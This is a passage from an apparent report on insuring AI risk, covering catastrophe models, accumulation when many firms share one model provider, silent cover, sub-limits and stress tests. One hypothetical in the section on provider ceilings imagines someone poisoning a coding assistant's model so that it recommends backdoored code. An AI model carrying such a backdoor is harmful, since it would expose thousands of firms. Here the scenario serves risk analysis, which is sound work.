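An example with one house and invented numbers shows the steps. The modeller begins with an event set, a long list of simulated storms, each with a path, a strength and a yearly frequency. For each storm, the model calculates the intensity at every site, such as a wind speed of 50 metres per second at this house. The exposure data gives the house's construction and value, say wood and $400,000. A vulnerability curve gives the share of its value that a wooden house loses at that wind speed. If this is 25%, the damage is $100,000. Finally, the model applies the policy's terms. If the owner pays a $10,000 deductible, the insurer loses $90,000. Adding up the insurer's losses over all the houses gives the cost of one storm, and the costs and frequencies of all the storms give the exceedance curve.

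Now suppose the event is a faulty update to an AI model that a shop's agent uses to issue refunds. The provider withdraws the update after six hours. The agent issues $2 million of refunds a day, or $500,000 in six hours. If 20% of that is wrong and staff recover half of the wrong payments, the shop loses $50,000, and its insurer pays $40,000 after the same deductible. Another firm that uses the same model to draft letters, which staff read before sending, probably loses nothing.

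| Step | Storm | AI | Evidence for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event set | simulated hurricanes | outages, faulty updates, tampering, withdrawal of a model | records of outages, little on the rest |
| Intensity | wind speed at each site | hours of outage, or share of outputs that go wrong | good for outages, no agreed scale for bad outputs |
| Exposure | location, construction, value | provider, tasks, permissions, money within reach | often the provider, seldom the tasks |
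| Vulnerability | damage at each wind speed | approvals, backups, ability to switch provider | mostly assumption |
| Loss | deductibles and limits | the same | contracts exist, but many don't mention AI |

The evidence is best for outages, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish status pages and accounts of past failures. But a status page is unlikely to record an update that makes a model slightly worse at reading contracts. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a storm comes from outside and does damage in proportion to something measurable, while a change in a model's behaviour has no obvious scale of severity. The paper gives this as a reason why nobody has issued catastrophe bonds for AI. Investors in these bonds lose money when a specified event occurs, such as a hurricane above a certain strength, but an outage at an AI provider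 may not correspond to the losses insurers have to pay.

Vulnerability is easier to investigate. A firm can switch off the model in a copy of its systems and see how long the work takes to recover, or feed in staged errors and count how many its staff catch. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers run such tests or require their customers to run them.

Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, notes that cyber insurers relied on exposure assessments, scenarios and catastrophe models before they had many claims to learn from, and expects AI insurers to do the same. This shows that insurers can sell policies this way, but not that their models were accurate. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, cyber insurers still pass half of their premiums on to reinsurers (companies that insure insurers), and a firm with cyber insurance recovers only 28% of its losses in the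 average breach. Nuclear insurers did better with very little data. They estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, and a later study found that this was about the right order of magnitude. A government report of the time had estimated one per 20,000.

### A thousand firms and one provider

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, and each has a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million because its AI system fails. The expected total loss is $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, the total exceeds $19 million in fewer than one year in 200.

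Now suppose that half of each firm's risk comes from one provider that all of them use. Each year, the provider has a 0.5% chance of a failure that costs every firm $1 million, and each firm also has a 0.5% chance of a failure of its own. The average total loss is still about $10 million, but there is a 0.5% chance each year of losing $1 billion. Insurers call it accumulation when one event causes many losses in different places.

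In the other 199 years out of 200, the total averages only $5 million, so a typical year looks better than when the losses were independent. An insurer with ten years of claims has a 95% chance of having seen no provider failure. If it has seen none and sets premiums from that record, it will charge about half of what the risk costs on average.

Even an insurer that knew the true average would struggle to offer cover at a price firms would pay. It must hold capital to pay the claims of a bad year, and investors want a return on that capital. If they want 8% a year, holding $19 million adds about $1,500 per firm to the expected loss of $10,000, while holding $1 billion adds $80,000. Leung and colleagues likewise conclude that a premium high enough to cover the largest shared loss would be more than any plausible customer would pay.

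AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company. He said they cannot price the loss from a failure in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once.

Small errors in the provider's failure rate can greatly change the loss the insurer plans for, and nobody can estimate an AI provider's failure rate to within 0.2 percentage points. Suppose the insurer plans for the loss it expects to exceed only once in 200 years. If the provider has a 0.6% chance of failing each year, that loss is $1 billion. If the chance is 0.4%, and each firm's own risk makes up the rest of its 1%, the loss is $15 million, because the provider is now expected to fail less than once in 200 years.

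Spreading the firms over several providers reduces the loss from any one failure. With four providers that serve 250 firms each and fail independently, the chance that at least one fails in a year rises to about 2%, but each failure costs $250 million instead of $1 billion. The scope for this is limited because three providers account for over 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Providers may also rent space in the same data centres or run on the same software, so four providers on the map could represent fewer than four independent risks.

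### CyberCube's six event families

CyberCube, which sells cyber risk models to insurers, published a framework in 2026 that could help modellers draw up an event set. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, sorts AI losses into six families of events.

| Event family | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Media, regulatory and protected information | the way developers build the AI creates legal liability | Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books |
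| Output generation failure | the AI gives bad information to a person, who acts on it | Deloitte Australia's partial refund for a A$440,000 report with invented citations |
| Automated decision failure | the AI makes a bad decision without a person in between | a lawsuit alleging that UnitedHealth's algorithm led to wrongful denials of care |
| AI physical perils | a bad decision injures people or damages property | a $243 million verdict against Tesla over a fatal crash |
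| Adversarial exploitation | attackers use AI, or manipulate somebody else's | a video call with deepfaked colleagues that cost the engineering firm Arup about $25.6 million |
| Supply chain and dependency failure | part of the AI supply chain fails or becomes unavailable | the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 model |

Supply chain failures are the most obvious source of accumulation, because a single one can affect every user of a model. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after three days of availability, under pressure from the American government, and restored it on 1 July with new restrictions. Firms had barely begun to depend on it, so the interruption probably did them little harm. Losing a model that thousands of firms had built into their daily work over a year would do more harm. The case also shows that the event set has to include political decisions as well as technical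 faults.

The families overlap. For example, if somebody tampers with a widely used AI model and it then approves fraudulent payments at 300 firms, the event began as a supply chain failure, but each firm experiences an automated decision failure. A modeller who estimates the two families separately might count the losses twice or treat 300 connected losses as independent. CyberCube's framework lists what to consider, with examples, but doesn't include frequencies or loss amounts.

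Laux and colleagues acknowledge that insurers can see little of how companies use AI. An outside scan can show that a company uses Claude, but it can't easily show what for. The insurer also wants to know how widely the company has deployed the model, which connectors to other systems it permits, whether another firm set up the workflows, and whether AI supplements its staff or replaces them. A questionnaire can help, but the answers soon go out of date, and even a well-meaning company may not know them. Laux and colleagues think insurers will need frequent observation from inside the company, with its consent. CyberCube might well sell such a service, but insurers do have difficulty getting this information.

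Zhu argues that insurers should get the missing information by asking what an AI system may change, and with whose approval, instead of whether a firm uses AI. He ranks AI systems by how much authority they are given, from assistants that only draft text, to copilots whose actions need a person's approval, to agents that carry out transactions, to groups of cooperating agents and systems that control machinery.

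Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers that use the same model provider, and a failure at that provider would cost $1 million for each customer that lets the model alter live records and nothing for the rest. The total loss would be $1 billion if all 1,000 customers allow this, but $200 million if only 200 do. An outside scan would show 1,000 users in either case.

### What usage data could add

Some usage data is public. Developers such as Anthropic publish breakdowns of the kinds of work people do with their models, and the US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. The Census survey includes firms that don't use AI, so it can show how adoption varies with industry and size. But a yes could mean that a firm uses AI to write advertisements or to run its payroll. Developers' breakdowns describe the tasks in more detail, but each covers only one company's products and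 doesn't identify the firms using them.

Combining an adoption survey with a provider's usage data may not show how many firms a shared failure would affect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurer has 1,000 customers in an industry where 40% of firms use AI, and that one provider has half the market. The insurer can expect about 200 of its customers to use that provider. The provider then publishes that 10% of its business tasks change live records. Those tasks could come from 20 firms that use the model for nothing else, or from all 200 firms, each using it that way a tenth of the time. If a shared failure costs each affected firm $1 million, the total is $20 million in the first case and $200 million in the second. The provider could distinguish between these cases, without naming any firms, by publishing how many firms give the model each level of permission.

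Any such map would quickly go out of date. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites an increase of over 300% in business spending on frontier AI in 2025, so an insurer that surveyed its customers in January would have had a poor picture of them by December. Spending is an imperfect measure of exposure, because it depends on prices and an agent that moves a million dollars may cost no more to run than one that summarises meetings.

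The report also compares incidents with usage. Between 2023 and 2025, an index of incidents roughly doubled each year, while an index of usage, based on message rates, business spending and the volume of text processed, grew by about 350% a year. Over two years, incidents therefore roughly quadrupled while usage grew about 20-fold, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80%. The report warns that the data is too noisy and covers too short a period for strong conclusions.

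An overall ratio can also fall even if no setting becomes safer. Suppose chat has one incident per 100 units of use and agents have one per unit. With 100 units of chat and 10 of agent use, there are 11 incidents in 110 units, or 10%. If chat then grows tenfold and agent use doubles, there are 30 incidents in 1,020 units, or 2.9%. The ratio has fallen by 71% even though both rates are unchanged and agent incidents have doubled, so an insurer of agents needs separate figures for them.

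Surveys might also provide evidence about vulnerability. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites two as a sign that underwriters are too optimistic. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in a Deloitte survey reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The underwriters may be too optimistic, but "adequate" is a lower bar than "mature", and they may have turned away the worst-run firms.

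The best usage data would come from the model providers, who can see how much each customer uses their models and often which tools the customer connects. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that insurers get this data through partnerships, as cyber insurers have done with cloud companies. Munich Re, a reinsurer, already ties the price of its AI performance cover to how much the AI is used. Usage data would help insurers estimate exposure more than vulnerability, since a provider can see that an agent made a payment but may not know whether anyone checked it.

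### Policies that don't mention AI

Applying policy terms can be one of the hardest steps of a catastrophe model for AI, though it is normally the easiest because the insurer wrote the terms. Insurers speak of silent cover when a policy neither includes nor excludes a risk. The term became common after the NotPetya malware of 2017 led to losses under policies not written with cyber attacks in mind. A loss like Arup's, which involved a deepfake, could cause similar disputes. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, explains that such a claim could fall under crime, cyber or social-engineering cover, and that the parties would probably argue over whether the employee made the transfer voluntarily.

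The most quoted figures on this come from *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (July 2026). Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, and its co-authors include people at insurers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI. The report estimates that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent cover. It also warns that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could reduce American GDP by several trillion dollars over five years if insurers withdrew cover and businesses stopped adopting AI.

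The report dates the 90% figure to March 2026 and cites another source for it. It also quotes the view that many insurers "don't know how exposed they are to AI risks" because they don't ask. If the total exposure is unknown, it's hard to see how anyone could have measured a share of it precisely. The figure is still plausible as a rough guess, since policies written specifically for AI are new and few firms can have bought them. It does not mean that insurers would have to pay 90% of the losses, because a court might find that a silent policy doesn't apply.

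The $100 billion is the assumed size of a disaster, so Rosanes calls it a risk scenario rather than a forecast, although PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) says the report "estimates" it. The report puts American losses from the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024 at tens of billions of dollars, and from the attacks of 11 September 2001 at about $150 billion in today's money. Other causes have therefore produced losses on this scale before. The scenario has no yearly probability, so it can't go on an exceedance curve, and it doesn't show which firms would suffer the damage.

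Readers can check the arithmetic behind a third figure, AIUC's estimate that about $200 billion of American GDP over ten years depends on insurers. AIUC started from the International Monetary Fund's estimate that AI will raise American GDP by up to 5.4%, or $1.97 trillion, and scaled this by the fund's score for how prepared the country is. Lowering the score from 0.77 to 0.71 removes $154 billion, and raising it to 0.79 adds $51 billion. AIUC chose both adjustments, and smaller ones would have produced a smaller estimate.

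Some in the industry regard such warnings as overblown and as part of a campaign to promote new AI insurance products, PYMNTS reports, citing the *Financial Times*. Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, answered that businesses can't adopt AI unless somebody has quantified and managed the risk. Similar caution applies to the claim by insurers specialising in AI, reported in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, that the largest developers face potential liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars.

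Sceptics fairly object that the headline numbers rest on thin evidence and come from people with something to sell. The argument about shared providers is less open to this objection because anyone can repeat its arithmetic, and because companies with other products to protect have acted on similar worries. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have all asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from standard liability policies. Insurers lose some business when they exclude a risk, so these requests are better evidence of concern than marketing material would be.

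Leung and colleagues tried to establish what insurers say they cover. They listed 55 threats, such as hallucination and deepfake fraud, and 26 insurance products or exclusions. Three people independently coded the resulting 1,430 pairs from public material, using language models to help find sources. The product expressly covered the threat in 243 pairs, was silent in 127, and excluded the threat in 91. The other 969 pairs had no public position. Express cover made up 53% of the 461 pairs with a position.

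This figure measures something different from the 90% silent figure, so the contrast between them is less reassuring than it sounds. The coding gives a niche product that few firms have bought the same weight as a standard cyber policy that thousands hold. Fourteen of the 26 products were on the list because they offered cover for AI, so a high share of express cover was to be expected. The coders also counted a threat as covered if the insurer's website named it, and Leung and colleagues say checking the actual policy wording would yield substantially fewer such cases.

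The coding is more useful for finding gaps. No public product covered losses that build up across many insurers' customers because they depend on the same few AI providers. AIUC's policy, which expressly covered 44 of the 55 threats, did not mention this one. A companion paper compared the same list of threats with 3,054 public incidents and found little relation between the threats insurers cover and those that occur. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual decline in a model's accuracy as the world changes, but none of the incidents involved it. Drift may be more common than this suggests, since a slow decline in accuracy seldom makes the news. Only three products covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

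### More attacks or one shared failure

So far, insurers' claims show little accumulation and little general rise in AI-assisted attacks. IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) describes a November study in which the insurer Allianz Commercial found that AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss in current claims. Allianz thinks the true exposure is larger, partly because insurers record AI losses under older headings such as cyber or crime.

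Allianz sorts AI losses into four types. Direct losses come from an AI system's own error. AI-related losses come from wider problems, such as misleading claims about a company's AI. In an AI-accelerated loss, attackers use AI to work faster or on a larger scale. In an AI-dependency loss, something else causes the initial trouble, but the firm relies so heavily on AI that recovery takes longer or costs more. These types describe AI's role in each loss but don't show whether several losses had the same cause, so a faulty update that hits 500 firms would appear as 500 separate direct losses.

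Suppose an insurer usually has ten AI losses a year and then has 40. Attackers may have become four times as productive, or a single provider failure may have caused 30 of the losses. The dates of the losses would help distinguish these explanations. If 40 independent losses are spread at random over a year, there is only about a 5% chance that at least one calendar week has five or more, so 30 in one week would point to a common cause.

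The insurer would also want to know which provider the victims used, but this is easy to misread when a few providers dominate. If 80% of the insurer's customers use one provider, about 24 of 30 unrelated victims will use it too. The insurer therefore has to compare the victims with its other customers, which requires an exposure map that includes firms without losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes an incident database that would record the model, product version, dates and root cause of each incident, which are the right fields to collect on the victims for this comparison.

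Even a genuine cluster need not involve a shared AI model. Laux and colleagues recount how a criminal used AI tools to break into more than 600 FortiGate security devices in at least 55 countries in January and February 2026. AI helped the attacker find devices whose controls were open to the internet and whose owners relied on weak passwords. The attacker didn't exploit a flaw in the devices themselves. This was accumulation, because one campaign caused hundreds of break-ins, but the victims may not have used AI at all. A map of which firms depend on which AI provider would not have identified them, though a list of firms with exposed devices and weak passwords might have.

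The distinction affects what an insurer should do. If attackers double each of the 1,000 firms' independent risk from 1% to 2%, the average yearly loss doubles to $20 million, and the loss expected to be exceeded less than once in 200 years rises from $19 million to about $32 million. Higher premiums and better defences at each firm can deal with that increase. With the shared provider, the average stays at $10 million, but the insurer has a 0.5% chance of losing $1 billion. Doubling the premium would raise only another $10 million a year towards that loss, so the insurer would do better to limit how much cover it sells to customers of the same provider.

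## Loss limits and stress tests without probabilities

An AI provider's chance of failing can't be estimated precisely enough for an insurer to decide how large a loss to plan for, so some insurers and regulators use methods that don't need probabilities. They calculate the most an insurer could lose from an event, or describe an event and estimate the loss, or start from a ruinous loss and look for events that could cause it.

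### Risk and uncertainty

These methods rest on a distinction between risk and uncertainty that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. He used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, such as house fires, and "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to belong to such a group. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *Redefining uncertainty in our unpredictable world* notes that John Maynard Keynes had similar doubts about probability around the same time.

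In August 2026 the reinsurer Gen Re explained the distinction with two urns, an example borrowed from Daniel Ellsberg. The first urn holds one amber marble and 19 blue ones, so a ticket that pays $100 if the next marble drawn is amber is worth $5. The second urn also holds 20 marbles, each amber or blue, but its frosted glass hides their colours, so the same ticket could be worth anything from nothing to $100.

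Gen Re thinks much of the worst AI and cyber risk resembles the frosted urn. It argues that a foundation model on which many systems depend has never failed at scale, so insurers have no record from which to estimate the frequency of such failures. Without a frequency, they can't calculate a probability or set a price. A catastrophe model will still produce a number, but it depends on an assumed distribution that nobody has estimated.

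People can dispute most of these steps. The NotPetya malware and the faulty CrowdStrike update each hit many firms at once, so an analyst could treat them as comparable to an AI model failure. But both involved ordinary software, and two events are too few to estimate a rate precisely. The estimate would still depend mostly on the analyst's prior, as it does after a few years with no incidents.

Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief, so they can assign one without a known frequency, even to an event that has never happened. If nothing suggests that amber is more common than blue in the frosted urn, they would put the chance at 50% and pay up to $50 for the ticket. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), a paper on existential risk from AI, says that decision theory offers strong arguments for treating all uncertainty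 this way.

Some argue that people can't avoid probabilities because their choices imply them. Suppose an insurer could lose $400 million in an AI failure and adds $200 to each of 10,000 yearly premiums to cover it. The insurer collects $2 million a year, which covers the expected loss only if the yearly chance of the failure is 0.5% or less. The insurer has therefore bet that the chance is no higher than 0.5%, even if nobody in the company wrote down a probability.

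Ellsberg's original puzzle shows why this doesn't settle the matter. In his version, the first urn is half one colour and half the other. Many people prefer to bet on that urn whichever colour wins, although the chances of the two colours in the unknown urn must add up to 100%, so they can't both be below 50%. A strict Bayesian calls this preference a mistake. Others think it is reasonable to prefer a known chance to a made-up one.

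A practical objection is that made-up probabilities may be too unstable to act on. If insurers disagreed about a $1 billion AI failure as much as the second panel of forecasters did about epidemics, one might charge $50,000 a year to cover the average loss and another $10 million. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, cites survey evidence that question wording affects experts' AI forecasts. It also quotes researchers who were puzzled that experts and superforecasters barely changed each other's estimates of extinction risk.

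The step from "no probability" to "no price" is also open to dispute, since people sometimes trade on rough guesses and charge extra for the uncertainty. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) propose catastrophe bonds that would pay out after an AI disaster. They guess that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would want a return of 10% to 14%, which covers the 2% and adds four to six times as much. Investors would then break even if the true loss were five to seven times the guess. This margin is generous but far too small to cover a 200-fold disagreement. Reti and Weil add that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would suggest the risk is higher than developers assume. It might equally suggest that investors have no idea what the risk is, which would support Gen Re's position.

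Asking several insurers to price the same AI failure independently could provide better evidence. Prices within a factor of two or three would support the Bayesians' view, especially if the estimates stayed consistent when the question changed from "What is the chance this year?" to "How many years until it happens?" Forecasters would also earn some trust if they gave each of 50 minor software compromises a 10% chance and about five happened, though less trust for estimates of one-in-1,000 chances. Prices that differed a hundredfold, or a series of incidents that nobody had thought to ask about, would support Gen Re's view.

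In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) worry more about events nobody has imagined than about missing probabilities. Knight's uncertainty concerns events that analysts can at least list. The paper argues that with frontier AI, analysts can't list what might happen, and they can't divide probability among events nobody has imagined.

### A ceiling for each provider

Gen Re's alternative is to limit the loss in the insurance contract. In its hypothetical example, an insurer has 10,000 mid-sized customers who each pay $15,000 a year for cyber cover, or $150 million in total. Each policy pays at most $2 million. About 2% of the customers have an ordinary incident each year, such as ransomware on one network, at an average cost of $250,000. These 200 claims cost $50 million a year, and the insurer can price them from its own records.

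Now suppose that 4,000 of the customers use the same AI coding assistant, and somebody poisons the underlying model so that it recommends code with a backdoor. The insurer has no record of such an event, but it knows that 4,000 policies at $2 million each can cost at most $8 billion, or 53 years of premiums.

The insurer could add a sub-limit (a lower maximum for one kind of loss) to the policies. If each policy pays at most $100,000 for losses from a shared software supplier, the ceiling for the coding assistant falls to $400 million, about 267% of the yearly premium. The ceiling is the same however likely the event is.

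Gen Re chose the figure with reinsurance in mind. Cyber reinsurers often take a fixed share of an insurer's premiums and losses, but many stop paying once their losses reach about 300% of the premiums they received. A reinsurer that takes half would receive $75 million in premiums and pay at most $225 million. With the sub-limit, a year that includes the backdoor costs $450 million ($400 million plus the usual $50 million), so the reinsurer's half exactly equals its $225 million maximum. Without the sub-limit, the year could cost $8.05 billion, and the insurer would have to pay more than $7.8 billion itself.

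The same calculation ranks providers. In the table, the coding assistant comes from Gen Re's example and the other two products are invented.

| Shared product | Customers that use it | Most that one failure can cost the insurer | Share of yearly premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI coding assistant | 4,000 | $400 million | 267% |
| AI customer-service agent | 1,500 | $150 million | 100% |
| AI document search | 800 | $80 million | 53% |

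An insurer could use this ranking to decide which provider's customers to stop taking on. The ranking doesn't show which product is most likely to fail or how much damage a failure would do. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, warns that the amount exposed is not an estimate of the loss. The customer-service agent could easily be the bigger danger if it can issue refunds by itself while programmers check everything the coding assistant writes.

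The ranking also fails for any dependency the insurer hasn't mapped. Suppose the coding assistant and the customer-service agent turn out to run on the same foundation model, and 1,000 customers use both. A fault in that model could reach 4,500 customers and cost $450 million, more than either product's ceiling. If 9,000 customers rely on a free software library the insurer never asked about, the true ceiling is $900 million. Policy limits still cap the total loss at $1 billion (10,000 policies at $100,000, or 667% of premium), but that cap can't rank unmapped providers because it is the same for all of them.

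The most an insurer could lose also depends on the policy's wording. A model clause for cyber policies defines a widespread event as one whose trigger affects at least a stated number of outside computer systems (it suggests five). It applies one limit to all the losses a policyholder suffers from that event, however many claims there are. Two separate events in one year could still cost twice that limit. If a court decided that a customer's general liability policy also covered the damage, the insurer that sold it might have to pay again.

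### Scenarios that ask only for the loss

A ceiling assumes that every affected policy pays its maximum, which will hardly ever happen. Stress tests give a less extreme figure by specifying the details of an event. R-BED uses "stressed loss" to mean the loss in a severe but plausible scenario, with the assumptions listed and no probability attached. It recommends that analysts report this figure, along with upper bounds, whenever they lack a defensible distribution of losses.

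If attackers use the backdoor at 20% of the 4,000 firms and each of those firms loses $600,000, the insurer loses $480 million under the original policies and $80 million with the sub-limit, compared with ceilings of $8 billion and $400 million. These figures are more realistic than the ceilings, but they depend on the assumed 20% and $600,000.

Lloyd's has used stress tests for decades. Its market is made up of syndicates, each a group of investors backing its own set of policies. In *Realistic Disaster Scenarios*, Lloyd's lists events for which every syndicate must estimate its losses, including a Florida windstorm, a Japanese earthquake, a terrorist attack and cyber incidents. Each syndicate must also invent two events that would hurt it in ways the listed events don't capture. This requirement would be useful for covering AI, since none of the compulsory scenarios is specific to it.

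Lloyd's adds up the answers to see how much the whole market could lose. According to its guidance for 2026, a syndicate's loss before reinsurance in most of the scenarios should not exceed 80% of its capital plus expected profit, and its loss after reinsurance should not exceed 30%. A syndicate with $500 million in capital and expected profit should therefore lose no more than $400 million before reinsurance and $150 million after. Lloyd's applies the same percentages to all of these scenarios, whether it expects the event once in 20 years or once in 500.

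The United States runs a similar exercise for terrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created a programme in which the government shares the largest terrorism losses with insurers. Since 2017 the Treasury has described an imaginary attack in each year's "data call" and asked insurers what they would have to pay. The Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) explains that insurers normally predict losses from past claims, but terrorism has produced too few for this method.

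The U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) describes a scenario in which terrorists blow up a cargo jet over Ashburn, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. The form gives the coordinates and the damage at each distance, from total destruction within 100 metres to 25% between 300 and 500 metres. Meanwhile, malware shuts down a large cloud provider. A quarter of its services return after 18 hours, a quarter after 36 hours, a quarter after three days and the rest after a week, so the average outage is about three days.

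Insurers put their total losses at about $14.6 billion. Property damage and injuries to workers came to only $1.6 billion, about the same as the total for the previous year's hypothetical attack on Newark, New Jersey. Cyber policies accounted for nearly all the rest. The exercise shows where losses would concentrate in this scenario, although nobody has estimated how likely the scenario is.

The total is hard to interpret, though, because the form tells each insurer to choose whichever cloud provider's failure would cost it the most. Suppose one insurer would lose $300 million if provider P failed and $200 million if Q failed, while another would lose $100 million and $250 million. Adding their worst cases gives $550 million, but P's failure would cost them $400 million in total and Q's $450 million. The Treasury could get more accurate totals, and rank the providers, by asking insurers what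 they would lose if each named provider failed. Other instructions make the total too low, for example by excluding small insurers, legal liability and fines.

Alongside such scenarios, the Treasury uses a commercial model in the same effectiveness report. The model simulates cyber attacks thousands of times and can produce exceedance curves with return periods from 20 to 1,000 years. Gen Re would presumably object that the far end of such a curve rests on assumptions. The scenario also rests on assumptions, but they are written on the form for anyone to read.

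Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want the government to set up a similar data call for AI catastrophes. They point out that planners already hold war games about AI, but that these don't produce the systematic loss estimates that insurers make every day with their own money at stake. The terrorism programme can compel insurers to answer, and at least 90% of the relevant ones do. It costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. Even if the loss estimates were poor, writing detailed scenarios might reveal precautions that somebody could take now.

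An AI catastrophe might be global, or set off further catastrophes, which would make it much harder to describe than a bomb in one city. According to the proposal, though, much of the damage would take familiar forms. Insurers already estimate the cost of a power cut or an epidemic, whatever caused it. This seems right for the harm itself, but insurers would also have to know which customers depend on the failed model, and their records of AI use are much worse than their records of buildings.

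The terrorism programme would also need more than a new scenario, because a faulty model update wouldn't count as terrorism. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, told the Treasury that the programme was not designed for cyber risk and that terrorism probably makes up only a fraction of the risks firms buy cyber insurance to cover.

Carpenter and his co-authors also argue that a data call would calm exaggerated fears, because underwriters would give little weight to implausible catastrophes. But the terrorism data call doesn't cover how plausible the attack is, so an insurer would report the same loss whether it thought the event likely or absurd. The calming effect would have to come from a further step, which *Dark Speculation* includes. One group writes the scenarios and a separate group of underwriters estimates their cost and probability, which reintroduces the probabilities that Gen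 Re considers unusable.

Whoever writes the scenarios decides which dangers get attention. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) discusses the shift from asking how likely an event is to asking what its effects would be, and warns that this way of thinking has many biases of its own. A cargo jet over a data centre is easier to picture than many banks' AI systems misreading the same market signal, and *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that existing financial stress tests don't check for correlated failures of AI models. It proposes a test that feeds such a signal to the models, measures how similarly they respond, and follows the effects on the market into a second round.

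### Working back from an unbearable loss

In a reverse stress test, a bank starts with an outcome such as insolvency, rather than a scenario, and asks "what events could lead to such an outcome". The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, described the method this way in 2009, in a passage that *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) quotes. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the method suits AI agents because analysts can't list the dangerous scenarios in advance.

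If a firm running the coding agents of setting B could not survive a $20 million loss, about 133 incidents at the average cost of $150,000 would ruin it. The agents begin 500 destructive actions a year, or 1.4 a day. If every review and backup stopped working, the agents would do $20 million of damage in 97 days, and somebody would surely notice before then. If a faulty update made destructive actions 100 times as common but the safeguards still stopped 96% of them, the same damage would take 24 days. If the faulty update came while the safeguards were not working, it would take about one day.

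The firm should therefore worry most about a cause that could produce both failures, such as an update to a model that both writes and reviews the code. It should also look for any single agent that can alter something worth more than $20 million, since one bad action there could be enough on its own. A firm that owned a plant like the one in setting C would identify the plant's control system at once, because a single accident there costs about $100 million.

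Insurers can do the same with their ceilings. Suppose Gen Re's hypothetical insurer could not survive losing more than $300 million in one event. With a $100,000 sub-limit, any provider used by more than 3,000 of its customers could threaten its survival. The coding assistant is used by 4,000, so the insurer would have to stop covering a quarter of them or cut the sub-limit to $75,000.

A reverse test usually finds many ways to reach the loss, and the analyst has to decide which to take seriously. Financial analysts often bring probabilities back in at this stage. *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios* (2026), for example, looks for the combination of market movements that best fits both the loss and the way those markets have moved together in the past. AI has little comparable history. An analyst could start with the paths that need the fewest safeguards to fail, but this relies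 on a rough judgement of probability, that one failure is more likely than two.

Working backwards still takes imagination, because the firm above will find the faulty update only if somebody thinks of it. But it's easier to work out how an agent could destroy a particular database than to work out what could go wrong with AI in general.

### Unequal chances and uninsured harm

None of these methods can compare a likely, moderate loss with an unlikely but vast one. A stress test produces the same $100 million figure for an accident at the plant whether the yearly chance is 2% or one in a million. A firm that always protected the setting with the largest stressed loss might spend its whole budget on an accident that never happens and keep losing about $3 million a year to its coding agents.

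A rough range of probabilities is sometimes enough to make a decision. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) gives the example of someone who puts a homeowner's chance of default between 10% and 30% and declines to be more exact. A safeguard that costs $500,000 a year and rules out the plant accident would pay for itself, on average, if the yearly chance of the accident were above 0.5%. Experts who put that chance between 1% and 4% can recommend the safeguard without agreeing on a number. A range of 0.1% to 3.9% wouldn't be enough, because part of it falls below 0.5%. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) describes a related approach called robust decision-making, in which planners look for an option that does tolerably well across many possible futures instead of the best option for one of them.

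Contract limits also cap only what an insurer pays. If the poisoned coding assistant cost each of the 4,000 firms $2 million, the sub-limit would reduce the insurer's bill from $8 billion to $400 million, and the firms would bear the other $7.6 billion. Their customers might also lose money, and many would be uninsured against it. CIR Magazine's *Lloyd's tool depicts systemic risk scenario born out of major cyber attack* reports that an imagined attack on several financial firms could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion. Limits in cyber policies would not reduce that loss. An AI-assisted epidemic might hardly appear in a cyber insurer's ranking, because the insurer's policies don't cover deaths.

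## Estimating risk when its timing is unknown

Policy limits cap what an insurer could pay after an AI disaster, but the insurer still has to set a premium for the next 12 months. Yearly probabilities usually come from past years, so they apply to the next year only if events keep happening at a steady rate. The rate is seldom steady with AI, because models, users, permissions, and attackers' and defenders' tools can all change within months. Suppose a type of incident happened at rates of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 a year over the past four years. The average is 0.94, but if the rate doubles again, there will be about four incidents next year. An insurer that charged for the average would collect less than a quarter of what it needs.

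### How quickly an estimate goes out of date

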